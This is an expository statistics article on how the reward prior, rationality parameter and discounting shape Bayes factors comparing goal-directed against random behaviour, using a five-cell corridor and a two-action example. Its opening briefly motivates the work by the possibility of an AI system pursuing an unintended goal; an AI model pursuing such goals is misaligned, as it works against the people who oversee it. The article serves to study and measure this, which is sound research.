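# How the reward prior affects Bayes factors between goal-directed and random behaviour

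## The two hypotheses and the Bayes factor between them

A Bayes factor is a ratio that measures how much better one hypothesis predicts a set of observations than another does. Researchers can use it to test whether an animal, a robot or a program is pursuing a goal. Under the reward-driven hypothesis, the system chooses actions that collect some reward at least fairly well. Under the random-policy hypothesis, every available action is equally likely at every step. The observer doesn't know what the reward is, so the first hypothesis has to cover many possible rewards, and the observer has to decide in advance how much weight to give each one. These weights are the reward prior. The same few actions can favour the reward-driven hypothesis under one reward prior and count against it under another.

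Interest in comparing these hypotheses comes partly from AI safety. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the premise that an AI system can pursue an unintended goal only if it behaves in a goal-directed way. The underlying idea is older. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, which means treating an object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. He also saw a difficulty. A lectern can be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this description correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett replied that the stance adds no predictive power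 in this case, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to fit. A Bayes factor guards against such tailoring by requiring the observer to assign weights to the possible desires before seeing the behaviour.

### A corridor with five cells

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world made of states and actions. For example, in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, the state is the cell the system occupies, and the two actions are left and right. The transitions are the rules for where each action leads. In this corridor, each action moves the system one cell in the chosen direction, except that a move into an end wall leaves it where it was.

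A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. If the goal is cell 5, the step that enters cell 5 has reward 1, every other step has reward 0, and the episode ends on arrival. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by two steps multiplies its value by 0.81. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

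$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total reward if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. From cell 2, three steps right reach cell 5, so $Q^*(2,\text{right}) = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. Stepping left first adds two moves, so $Q^*(2,\text{left}) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.656$.

### Two models of imperfect choice

To predict actions from a reward, an observer needs a rule that connects the two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule a behavioural model. Although they warn that any simple rule will misdescribe people to some degree, two simple rules are enough here.

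Under softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann-rational choice, better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly choices follow differences in value. At $\beta = 0$ choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the system almost always takes the best action. For $\beta > 0$, mistakes that lose more value are rarer. Because $\beta$ multiplies $Q^*$, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

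Under ε-greedy choice, the system takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks uniformly among all its actions. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the better one has probability 0.9 and the worse one 0.1, regardless of the gap in their values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that ε-greedy behaviour therefore reveals only which action is best, whereas softmax-type behaviour also carries information about relative values. For example, a prize of 1 in cell 5 produces the same ε-greedy behaviour as a prize of 1,000 there, but different softmax behaviour. The size of the rewards in the prior therefore matters only for the softmax model.

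### Averaging over goals

Suppose the observer has a record $D$ of $n$ states and the actions taken in them. For a given reward $R$, the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the product of the probabilities of those actions under the chosen behavioural model. Under the random-policy hypothesis, the likelihood is $1/k^n$ if there are always $k$ actions to choose from. Both likelihoods omit the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same under both hypotheses and cancel in the Bayes factor.

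The reward-driven hypothesis does not name a reward, so its score is an average over the reward prior $p(R)$:

$$P(D \mid \text{reward-driven}) = \int P(D \mid R)\, p(R)\, dR$$

With a finite list of goals the integral is a weighted sum. Statisticians call this quantity the marginal likelihood. The Bayes factor is the marginal likelihood of the reward-driven hypothesis divided by that of the random-policy hypothesis, so values above 1 favour a goal. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, the standard review, stress that the unknown parameters have to be averaged out and not set to their best-fitting values. They also give the step to a probability:

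$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{prior odds}$$

If the posterior odds are $o$, the posterior probability of the reward-driven hypothesis is $o/(1+o)$.

The system now starts in cell 2 and moves right three times, ending in cell 5. The observer considers two candidate goals, cell 5 and cell 1, and gives each a weight of one half. Under ε-greedy choice with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the three moves have probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ if the goal is cell 5 and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ if it is cell 1. The softmax column uses $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. All the corridor figures are original calculations and can be redone by hand.

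| | ε-greedy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood if the goal is cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.607 |
| Likelihood if the goal is cell 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Marginal likelihood, reward-driven | 0.365 | 0.305 |
| Marginal likelihood, random policy | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Bayes factor | 2.92 | 2.44 |
| Posterior probability from even prior odds | 0.74 | 0.71 |

So the evidence weakly favours a goal. On the scale that Kass and Raftery recommend, a factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything higher is very strong. Even for a system that never made a mistake, the factor could not exceed 4 here, because half the prior weight is on the wrong goal and random choice produces three right moves one time in eight. In a longer corridor with the same $\varepsilon$, the factor would pass 20 after seven right moves in a row.

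The Bayes factor can also be interpreted without assuming that either hypothesis is true. As Kass and Raftery point out, its logarithm is the difference between the two hypotheses' cumulative scores for predicting each new observation from the earlier ones. In the ε-greedy case, the first right move has probability 0.5 under the reward-driven hypothesis, the second 0.82 and the third 0.89, while each has probability 0.5 under random choice. The first move is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence of a goal. It indicates which goal the agent may have, but only the later moves test whether the agent has it.

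If the record is instead right, left, right, the ε-greedy likelihoods become 0.081 and 0.009, their average is 0.045, and the Bayes factor falls to 0.36. It now favours random choice, because moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 fits neither goal.

### Why some reward always fits

If rewards on state-action pairs are unrestricted, any deterministic policy, however pointless, is optimal for some reward, so searching for the best-fitting reward instead of averaging over rewards always succeeds. One such reward is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action, which gives the policy the maximum reward at every step. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention this construction in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, along with the simpler one of a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

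Random-looking policies are no harder to explain. For any policy that gives every action some positive probability, set

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \max_b \log \pi(b \mid s)\right]$$

The most probable action in each state then earns 0 and the others earn less. The best total reward from any state is therefore 0, so future rewards don't affect the choice and $Q^*$ equals $R$. Substituting this into the softmax formula gives the policy's own probabilities. For example, if a system goes left in cell 3 with probability 0.8, then with $\beta = 1$ the reward is 0 for left and about −1.39 for right, and softmax choice gives left a probability of $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$.

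Cao and colleagues prove a more general version for a close relative of this model, in which the system also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. There the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ works as it stands, with $\lambda$ in the role of $1/\beta$, and so does every member of the family

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $v$ is any function of the state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same result and confirms that no other rewards are compatible with the policy. A count shows how much slack remains. In the corridor a reward function has ten numbers (five cells, two actions each), whereas a policy fixes only five, so five are left free even after the observer knows the policy perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning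 with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats the log-policy reward as a trivial solution: copy the behaviour, take logarithms, and the fit is as good as it can be.

The shortcut fails for the dithering system. Going right in cell 2 and left in cell 3 is a consistent policy, so some state-action reward makes the record right, left, right almost certain. That reward gives a ratio of nearly 8 in favour of a goal, whereas the average over two goals gave 0.36. The best-fitting ratio can also never fall below 1, because constant rewards reproduce random choice exactly. It therefore can't test whether a system has a goal, since no result would count against one. This is a mathematical version of the problem with Dennett's lectern.

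Restricting the rewards helps, but a restriction is itself a prior that gives zero weight to the excluded rewards. For example, if rewards depend only on the state, two actions with the same consequences must have the same value, so a consistent preference between them is evidence against the goal-directed hypothesis.

The behavioural model is also an assumption. A system that heads right may want cell 5 and choose well, or want cell 1 and choose as badly as possible, and its moves look the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine which combination of planning method and reward produced a policy, and that a reasonable preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. A Bayes factor for goal-directedness is therefore valid only under the softmax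 or ε-greedy rule used to calculate it.

### Prior odds outside, reward prior inside

The calculation uses two priors that are easy to confuse. The reward prior affects the Bayes factor, but the prior odds, which express how plausible the observer found a goal of any kind before the first move, do not. For example, three ε-greedy moves to the right give a Bayes factor of 2.92 whatever the prior odds. An observer who starts at even odds ends with a probability of 0.74 that there is a goal, while one who starts at odds of 1 to 9 for a goal ends at 0.24.

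The Bayes factor depends on the reward prior. If cell 5 has a weight of 0.9 instead of one half, the same three moves yield a Bayes factor of 5.25. With a weight of 0.1, they yield 0.59, which is evidence for random choice. The evidence favours random choice whenever the weight is below about 0.17. Analysts often try to keep opinion out of the analysis by reporting the Bayes factor and letting readers supply their own prior odds, but this doesn't remove the effect of the reward prior. Kass and Raftery see the need for such priors as both good and bad, because they let an analyst include outside information but are hard to set when there is none.

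The usual reward priors come from inverse reinforcement learning, where they are used to infer a reward from behaviour rather than to test whether the behaviour is goal-directed. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) put this inference in Bayesian form, with softmax choice as the likelihood and a prior over rewards. It attached rewards to states only, to avoid overfitting, and most of its priors drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution. An observer with no idea of the rewards could use a uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. For problems where most states matter little, the paper suggested a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, both of which peak at zero. For planning problems, with a few valuable goal states and many poor ones, it suggested a Beta distribution with peaks at the two ends of the range. It also allowed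 a flat prior over all real numbers, but that prior is no use for a Bayes factor, because its integral is infinite and the marginal likelihood is left with an arbitrary multiplier.

Ramachandran and Amir's method assumes that the observed "expert" is maximising some reward and infers only which one. The marginal likelihood is hard to compute and cancels when two rewards are compared, so their sampling algorithm leaves it out. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) drops it for the same reason. But testing whether the expert has a goal at all requires the marginal likelihood, because it is the numerator of the Bayes factor. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses it this way, with mechanical "devices" as the rival hypothesis.

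Xu and Rivera apply the comparison to whole policies instead of short records. The corridor allows $2^5 = 32$ deterministic policies, so sampling uniformly gives each one a probability of 1/32. Their second procedure draws a reward function at random and then picks a near-optimal policy for it. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by dividing its probability under the second procedure by its probability under the first, which gives a Bayes factor. To estimate it, they train a classifier to guess which procedure produced a given policy. With even prior odds, if the classifier gives the second procedure probability $p$, the estimated Bayes factor is $p/(1-p)$.

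## How the width of the reward prior changes the Bayes factor

In the corridor example, the observer knew the size of the prize but not its location. Usually the size is unknown too, so the reward prior must cover both small and large rewards. The prior's width, relative to the noise in the system's choices, can determine whether the same behaviour is evidence for a goal or for random choice. Statisticians encountered this problem in the 1950s when testing whether the mean of a normal distribution equals one exact value.

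### Lindley's and Bartlett's results for a normal mean

Suppose a researcher takes $n$ measurements from a normal distribution with known standard deviation $\sigma$ and unknown mean $\mu$. The null hypothesis is that $\mu = \mu_0$. The alternative gives $\mu$ a normal prior centred on $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the prior width. The statistic $z = \sqrt{n}(\bar{x}-\mu_0)/\sigma$ is the difference between the sample mean $\bar{x}$ and $\mu_0$, measured in standard errors.

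Under the null hypothesis, $\bar{x}$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Under the alternative, averaging over $\mu$ adds $\tau^2$ to that variance. Dividing the first normal density by the second gives

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1+\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}}\;\exp\left[-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}\right]$$

The subscript 01 puts the null hypothesis on top, so values above 1 favour the null, the reverse of the Bayes factor for goals.

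Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 that if $z$ stays fixed as the sample grows, the Bayes factor eventually favours the null hypothesis, however large $z$ is. This happens because the exponential term levels off at $e^{-z^2/2}$ while the square root keeps growing. In an example from *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013), with $\tau = \sigma$, even prior odds, 16,818 measurements and a $z$ of 1.96, the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95%, although a significance test rejects it at the 5% level.

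M. S. Bartlett's result, from the same year, concerns what happens when the prior widens and the data stay fixed. As Cousins (2014) recounts in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Lindley had used a prior that was constant over an interval but had left out the interval's length, and Bartlett pointed out that this length multiplies the Bayes factor. For a wide prior, $BF_{01}$ is close to $(\tau\sqrt{n}/\sigma)\,e^{-z^2/2}$, which grows without limit as $\tau$ increases. A sample mean three standard errors from $\mu_0$ favours the null once $\tau$ exceeds about 90 standard errors. At five standard errors, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics, $\tau$ has to exceed about 270,000 standard errors. Cousins finds examples in that field where $\tau$ is large enough, relative to the standard error, for a result of four standard errors to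 favour the null.

For a fixed $z$, the formula depends on $n$ and $\tau$ only through $n\tau^2/\sigma^2$, so Bartlett's and Lindley's results are algebraically the same. But they describe different situations, and *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) analyses them as separate paradoxes. Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, consider only Bartlett's a real problem in practice. Lindley's depends on $z$ staying fixed as data accumulate, which it tends not to do. If the null hypothesis is false, $z$ grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the evidence against the null grows faster than the square root in the formula. If the null is true, $z$ stays moderate and the factor correctly moves towards the null. Robert makes the same point.

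If the null is false, more data help protect an observer from a badly chosen $\tau$, but at any given sample size a wide enough prior reverses the result. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) notes that two Bayesians could still strongly disagree after Bartlett's correction.

A standard example, which Ormerod and colleagues take from the philosophical literature on Lindley's paradox, shows how strongly the width of the prior can affect the Bayes factor. In an experiment on psychokinesis, subjects tried to influence a random event generator and had 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, or about 50.02%. A significance test gives a p-value of about 0.0003, but with a standard prior on the success probability, the Bayes factor favours pure chance by about 19 to 1. An original calculation with a normal prior on the log-odds of success gives 13 to 1 against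 chance if the prior width is 0.01, and the two hypotheses tie at a width of about 0.13. An observer who expects any psychokinetic effect to be tiny therefore draws the opposite conclusion from one who expects a large effect.

### Twenty choices between two actions

The test for a goal has the same structure when a system repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. Let $d$ be the reward of the first action minus the reward of the second. Under softmax choice with $\beta = 1$, the system takes the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The null hypothesis is random choice, which corresponds to $d = 0$. Under the reward-driven hypothesis, $d$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$.

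If the system takes the first action $k$ times in $n$ choices, the Bayes factor in favour of a goal is

$$BF(\tau) = 2^n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{kd}}{(1+e^{d})^n}\;\frac{e^{-d^2/2\tau^2}}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\;dd$$

As $\tau$ approaches 0, the prior concentrates at $d=0$. The reward-driven hypothesis then makes the same predictions as random choice, and the Bayes factor tends to 1.

When $\tau$ is large and the record contains both actions, only moderate values of $d$ fit the record. Over that range the prior density is nearly constant at $1/(\tau\sqrt{2\pi})$, so it comes out of the integral. Substituting $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns what remains into a beta function:

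$$BF(\tau) \approx \frac{2^n B(k,\,n-k)}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad B(k,n-k) = \frac{(k-1)!\,(n-k-1)!}{(n-1)!}$$

Doubling a large $\tau$ therefore halves the factor, as in Bartlett's result.

If the record is perfectly consistent ($k=n$), the Bayes factor instead tends to $2^{n-1}$ as the prior widens. A very wide prior puts half its weight on large positive values of $d$, which fit the record almost perfectly, and half on large negative values, which make it almost impossible. The marginal likelihood therefore tends to one half.

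The table gives the Bayes factor for two records of 20 choices. All figures for the two-action example, including these, are original calculations that readers can check by numerical integration.

| Prior width $\tau$ | First action 15 times in 20 | First action 20 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 222 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 6,790 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 66,500 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 258,000 |
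| 10 | 0.71 | 380,000 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 509,000 |
| Limit as $\tau$ grows | 0 | 524,288 |

For 15 out of 20, the factor peaks at about 3.8 near $\tau = 1$, which is positive evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. It falls below 1 at about $\tau = 7.1$, and at $\tau = 100$ the same record favours random choice by about 14 to 1. For 20 out of 20, the factor keeps rising towards its limit as $\tau$ increases.

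This happens because a wide prior, though meant to express ignorance about the reward, expresses great confidence about the behaviour. A system with $d = 2.94$ takes its preferred action 95% of the time. With $\tau = 100$, only 2.3% of the prior weight lies on differences smaller than that, so the reward-driven hypothesis predicts near-perfect consistency, and five lapses in twenty are strong evidence against it. In the normal-mean problem, by contrast, a wider prior predicts more scattered sample means, so unlimited width does not help the hypothesis explain any finite observation. Choice probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1, so a very wide prior concentrates its weight near those bounds, with about half of it where a perfect record is almost certain.

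A single lapse puts a record in the other group. With 19 first actions in 20, the factor is 878 at $\tau = 1$ and about 220 at $\tau = 100$. Compared with a perfect record, the lapse divides the factor by about 8 at $\tau = 1$ and by about 2,300 at $\tau = 100$. The factor still favours a goal until $\tau$ reaches about 22,000, so only an extreme width changes the direction of the evidence from a nearly perfect record, although much smaller widths change its strength.

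The Occam factor, which is the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting reward, also describes this loss. For 15 out of 20 choices, the best-fitting difference is $d = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which makes the data 13.7 times as likely as random choice does. The Occam factor falls from 0.28 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.005 at $\tau = 100$. Adding candidate goals also spreads the prior over rewards that fit badly, but it divides the weight among separate goals instead of among strengths of one preference.

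### The same $z$ in a longer record

Lindley's result also applies here. For $n$ choices the statistic is $z = (2k-n)/\sqrt{n}$, so $k=15$ out of 20 gives $z^2 = 5$. A longer record can have the same $z$ only if the system's preference is weaker, as the following table shows for $\tau = 1$.

| Choices | First action taken | Share | Bayes factor for a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 3.77 |
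| 500 | 275 | 55% | 1.07 |
| 2,000 | 1,050 | 52.5% | 0.54 |
| 200,000 | 100,500 | 50.25% | 0.054 |

Near $d = 0$, the two-action problem behaves like the normal-mean problem with $\sigma = 2$, so the textbook formula can reproduce the third row. With $n = 2{,}000$ and $\tau = 1$, the ratio $n\tau^2/\sigma^2$ is 500, and the formula gives

$$\frac{e^{2.5\,\times\,500/501}}{\sqrt{501}} \approx 0.54$$

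A share of 52.5% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. A prior with $\tau = 1$ puts only 8% of its weight on differences that small, so this record is a poor match for the preferences the observer expected. If the observer had expected weak preferences and set $\tau$ at 0.09, the same 2,000 choices would give a Bayes factor of 3.3. Both widths are mathematically valid, but "pursuing a goal" means having a preference strong enough to notice in a few dozen choices when $\tau = 1$, and having a slight bias when $\tau = 0.09$.

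The paradox disappears if the bias is real and the observer keeps watching. If the system continues to choose the first action 52.5% of the time, then after 20,000 choices it will have taken that action 10,500 times, $z$ will have risen to about 7.1, and the factor at $\tau = 1$ will be about a billion. The outcome therefore depends much more on the prior width for a short record than for a long record of the same behaviour.

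### Trading rationality against reward size

The example so far has held $\beta$ at 1. Since softmax behaviour depends only on the product $\beta d$, a prior of width $\tau$ on $d$ acts like one of width $\beta\tau$ at $\beta = 1$. If an observer keeps the same reward prior, with $\tau = 1$, but assumes $\beta = 10$, the relevant table entry is the one for width 10, where the Bayes factor for 15 out of 20 is 0.71 instead of 3.77.

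Choice data can't separate the scale of the rewards from the scale of the noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the fact that, when the noise scale is fixed, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities reveals only a difference in $Q$ values. If the noise scale is also unknown, the data don't reveal the size of that difference either. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) states this for games, where behaviour depends only on $Q$ divided by a temperature, the counterpart of $1/\beta$, so multiplying the reward parameters and the temperature by the same number explains the behaviour equally well. The same limit applies to research on how people choose travel routes, where *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) lists reward rescaling among the changes that observers cannot detect if the noise scale changes to match.

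A prior on $\beta$ is therefore also a prior on width. If $d$ has width 1 and the observer gives equal weight to $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the Bayes factor for 15 out of 20 is the average of the table entries at those widths, about 1.86. With a continuous prior on $\beta$, the average becomes an integral over the whole curve.

The combined prior can differ a good deal from either of its parts, even when neither part looks extreme. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives rewards independent Gaussian priors centred at zero and gives an entropy parameter an exponential prior, on the assumption that most demonstrations contain little randomness. If such a parameter acts as $1/\beta$ and both scales are 1 in the two-action example, about 22% of the combined prior weight falls on systems that take their preferred action more than 95%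 of the time, compared with 0.3% when $\beta$ is held at 1. The share is larger because an exponential prior has its highest density at zero noise, and dividing by a number near zero produces very large values of $\beta d$.

Researchers who infer rewards can often ignore this problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if a system follows the softmax rule, assuming the wrong $\beta$ only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. The ranking of policies from best to worst stays the same, and for most uses the ranking is what matters. Accordingly, most Bayesian methods require the user to choose $\beta$ in advance, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. For example, the likelihood in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contains a confidence parameter that plays the role of $\beta$.

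Even for inferring rewards, the choice has some effect when data are scarce. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested four values of $\beta$ in gridworlds, ranging from random behaviour to optimal experts. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when it assumed the expert was less rational than it really was, and slightly underestimating rationality generally did less harm than overestimating it. The two-action table shows a similar asymmetry. Guessing a width ten times too small reduces the Bayes factor from 3.77 to 1.10, which is nearly no evidence, while guessing one ten times too large reduces it to 0.71, which favours the wrong hypothesis.

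Skalse and Abate prove that a continuous behavioural model can remove the dependence on scale only if it predicts the same policy for every reward, in which case behaviour carries no information about goals. Suppose a model predicts the same policy for $R$ and $cR$ for every positive $c$. As $c$ approaches 0, $cR$ approaches the reward that is zero everywhere, so by continuity the policy for $R$ must equal the policy for the zero reward. This holds for every $R$, so all rewards lead to the same policy. A model that ignores scale but still distinguishes between rewards must therefore be discontinuous at the zero reward, so that an arbitrarily small preference can produce a definite change in behaviour.

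### Discounting and horizon

In longer tasks, softmax choice depends on differences in $Q^*$, and the discount factor and the horizon rescale those differences. Whether the differences grow or shrink depends on the environment. In the corridor, a system $m$ steps from the prize gains $\gamma^{m-1}(1-\gamma^2)$ by stepping towards it instead of away. For cell 2, three steps from a prize of 1, this gain is 0.154 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.0195 at $\gamma = 0.99$, because a detour loses little value when discounting is weak. With $\beta = 10$, the predicted chance of a step towards the prize falls from 82% to 55%. Raising $\gamma$ here therefore affects behaviour in the same way as narrowing the prior.

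Now suppose each choice commits the system permanently to one of two rooms whose rewards per step differ by $d$. The difference in value is $d/(1-\gamma)$. If the prior on $d$ has width 0.1 and $\beta = 1$, the effective width is 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Choosing the first room in 15 of 20 separate trials would support a goal at $\gamma = 0.9$ but random choice at $\gamma = 0.99$. Without discounting, a commitment lasting $H$ steps multiplies the width by $H$.

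A wrong discount factor also causes errors that adjusting $\beta$ cannot fix. In the corridor, the stakes in cell 2 are 81% of those in cell 4 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but 98% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Changing $\gamma$ therefore changes how serious mistakes are relative to each other, as well as the overall scale. Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee for a wrong $\beta$ does not extend to a wrong discount factor. For the standard models, the inferred reward may have different optimal policies from the true one, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

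*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the corridor, where the episode ends on arrival, adding 1 to the reward for every step would reward the system for never arriving, so the Bayes factor depends on the centre of the prior as well as its width.

### When width drops out

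Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies by total reward, so the optimal policies stay the same, but the softmax policy for a fixed $\beta$ changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises which changes of reward leave each kind of policy the same. The full set of optimal policies stays the same under any change that preserves which actions are best. The softmax policy stays the same only under changes that preserve every difference in $Q^*$ between actions in the same state, such as the potential terms $v(s)$ that appeared earlier.

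For an optimal system in the two-action example, only the sign of $d$ matters. If the prior gives probability $q$ to the first action being better, choosing that action all 20 times yields a Bayes factor of $q \times 2^{20}$, and any mixture of actions yields 0. With a prior symmetric around zero, $q$ is one half and the factor is 524,288, which is also the limit for a softmax system as the prior's width grows without bound. The form of the prior still matters because it determines $q$ and, in larger environments, how often each policy is optimal.

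Under ε-greedy choice, the Bayes factor doesn't depend on the reward's scale either, but it does depend on the noise level, so the observer still has to specify how consistent a goal-directed system should be. For 15 out of 20, the Bayes factor at any width is 6.8 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 1.08 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 0.0035 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

### Why unlimited width fails

Statisticians have proposed several ways to handle Bartlett's result. Robert denies that it is a paradox. He argues that as the prior widens, the weight it gives to any region compatible with the data approaches zero, and that someone who is completely undecided about the alternative has no good reason to choose it over a definite null value. He concludes that improper priors, whose total weight is infinite, should not be used to test a single exact value.

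In the two-action example, a flat prior with arbitrary constant density $c$ on all values of $d$ gives a "Bayes factor" of about $18c$ when the first action is chosen 15 times out of 20. When it is chosen all 20 times, the integral is infinite. On this view, an observer has not stated a testable reward-driven hypothesis until they say how strongly a goal should influence behaviour.

In 1993 Robert suggested another response, which was to lower the prior probability of the null hypothesis as the prior widens, so that the two effects cancel. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, examine every way of doing this for a normal mean and find that none works at infinite width. Whatever the data, the null's posterior probability goes to one if its prior probability falls too slowly, and to zero if it falls too fast. If it falls at the rate that balances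 the two effects, the null has a prior probability of zero but a positive posterior probability, which is incoherent. Goals add a further difficulty, because a perfectly consistent record needs no compensation. Raising the prior odds on a goal in proportion to $\tau$ would stabilise the result for 15 out of 20, but would make a goal certain after 20 out of 20.

Villa and Walker propose choosing a finite width by the error rate it produces. Suppose an observer declares a goal whenever the Bayes factor for 20 choices exceeds 3. At $\tau = 1$ this requires at least 15 choices of the same action, which a random system makes 4.1% of the time. At $\tau = 10$ it requires 17, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.26%. But the wider prior also misses more real preferences. A system that takes the first action with probability 0.75 passes the test 62% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 23% at $\tau = 10$.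 An observer with no feeling for reward units can choose between these error rates, though the choice then depends on the number of trials as well as on beliefs about rewards.

### Priors without a preferred scale

Another option is a prior that favours no scale. In *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, Fowlie (2020) derives the prior on a normal mean that makes the Bayes factor independent of sample size when $z$ is fixed. The likelihood depends on $\mu$ and $n$ only through $\sqrt{n}\mu/\sigma$, so the prior must keep its form when $\mu$ is multiplied by any positive number. The solution is $p(\mu) = c/|\mu|$, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range, such as 0.1 to 1 and 1 to 10.

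This prior is improper because there are infinitely many such ranges in both directions. Fowlie therefore cuts it off at a smallest magnitude $a$ and a largest magnitude $b$. With this truncation, the Bayes factor stays roughly constant as the sample grows until the best-fitting $\mu$ leaves the permitted range, after which Lindley's result applies again.

This prior represents an observer who has no idea whether a goal would bias choices slightly or determine them completely. For 15 first actions in 20 choices, the Bayes factor is 2.2 if $|d|$ can range from 0.1 to 10, 1.36 for 0.01 to 100, and 1.07 for 0.001 to 1,000. Changing these limits affects the Bayes factor much less than changing $\tau$ does under the normal prior. For the longer record of 2,000 choices with the same $z$, the Bayes factor is 0.95 with the range from 0.01 to 100 and 0.54 with the normal prior at $\tau = 1$.

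The benefit of this stability is modest, because the prior can hardly produce strong evidence against a goal from a mixed record. Fowlie shows that if the limits move outwards symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the factor for the normal mean stays above one quarter in the limit. In the two-action example, the limit for any record containing both actions is one half. Half the prior weight ends up on reward differences so small that the system is practically random, and the other half on differences so large that they rule out the record. The first half predicts the data exactly as well as the random-policy hypothesis, a problem that nearly constant rewards raise more generally. If the system chooses the same action 20 times out of 20, the factor approaches about 262,000, half the limit under a normal prior.

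Fowlie also reinterprets the test. Every proper prior gives more weight to some scales than to others, so the researcher is testing whether the mean is zero or roughly the size that the prior makes likely. An observer testing for a goal is likewise comparing random behaviour with preferences of about the expected strength. A low Bayes factor can then mean that the system has a goal, but one that affects its behaviour less, or less consistently, than the observer assumed.

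### Cake priors

Ormerod and colleagues try to keep very wide priors and still get usable results with "cake priors", named after having one's cake and eating it. They widen the priors under both hypotheses together, at rates that depend on how many parameters each hypothesis has, so that the troublesome terms in the Bayes factor cancel. If hypothesis $j$ has $d_j$ parameters, its prior variance grows in proportion to $h^{1/d_j}$ as $h$ goes to infinity. The prior for a hypothesis with more parameters therefore widens more slowly in each direction, and the total volume each prior covers grows at the same rate.

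The random-policy hypothesis has no parameters, so it has no prior to widen. Ormerod and colleagues handle this case by adding an imaginary second sample that has the same unknown mean under both hypotheses. The null then has one parameter and the alternative two, and the imaginary sample favours neither. In the limit, the Bayes factor for a one-parameter alternative against a null with no parameters is the likelihood ratio at the best-fitting parameter value, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. They derive this for a normal mean, and it applies approximately to other regular models.

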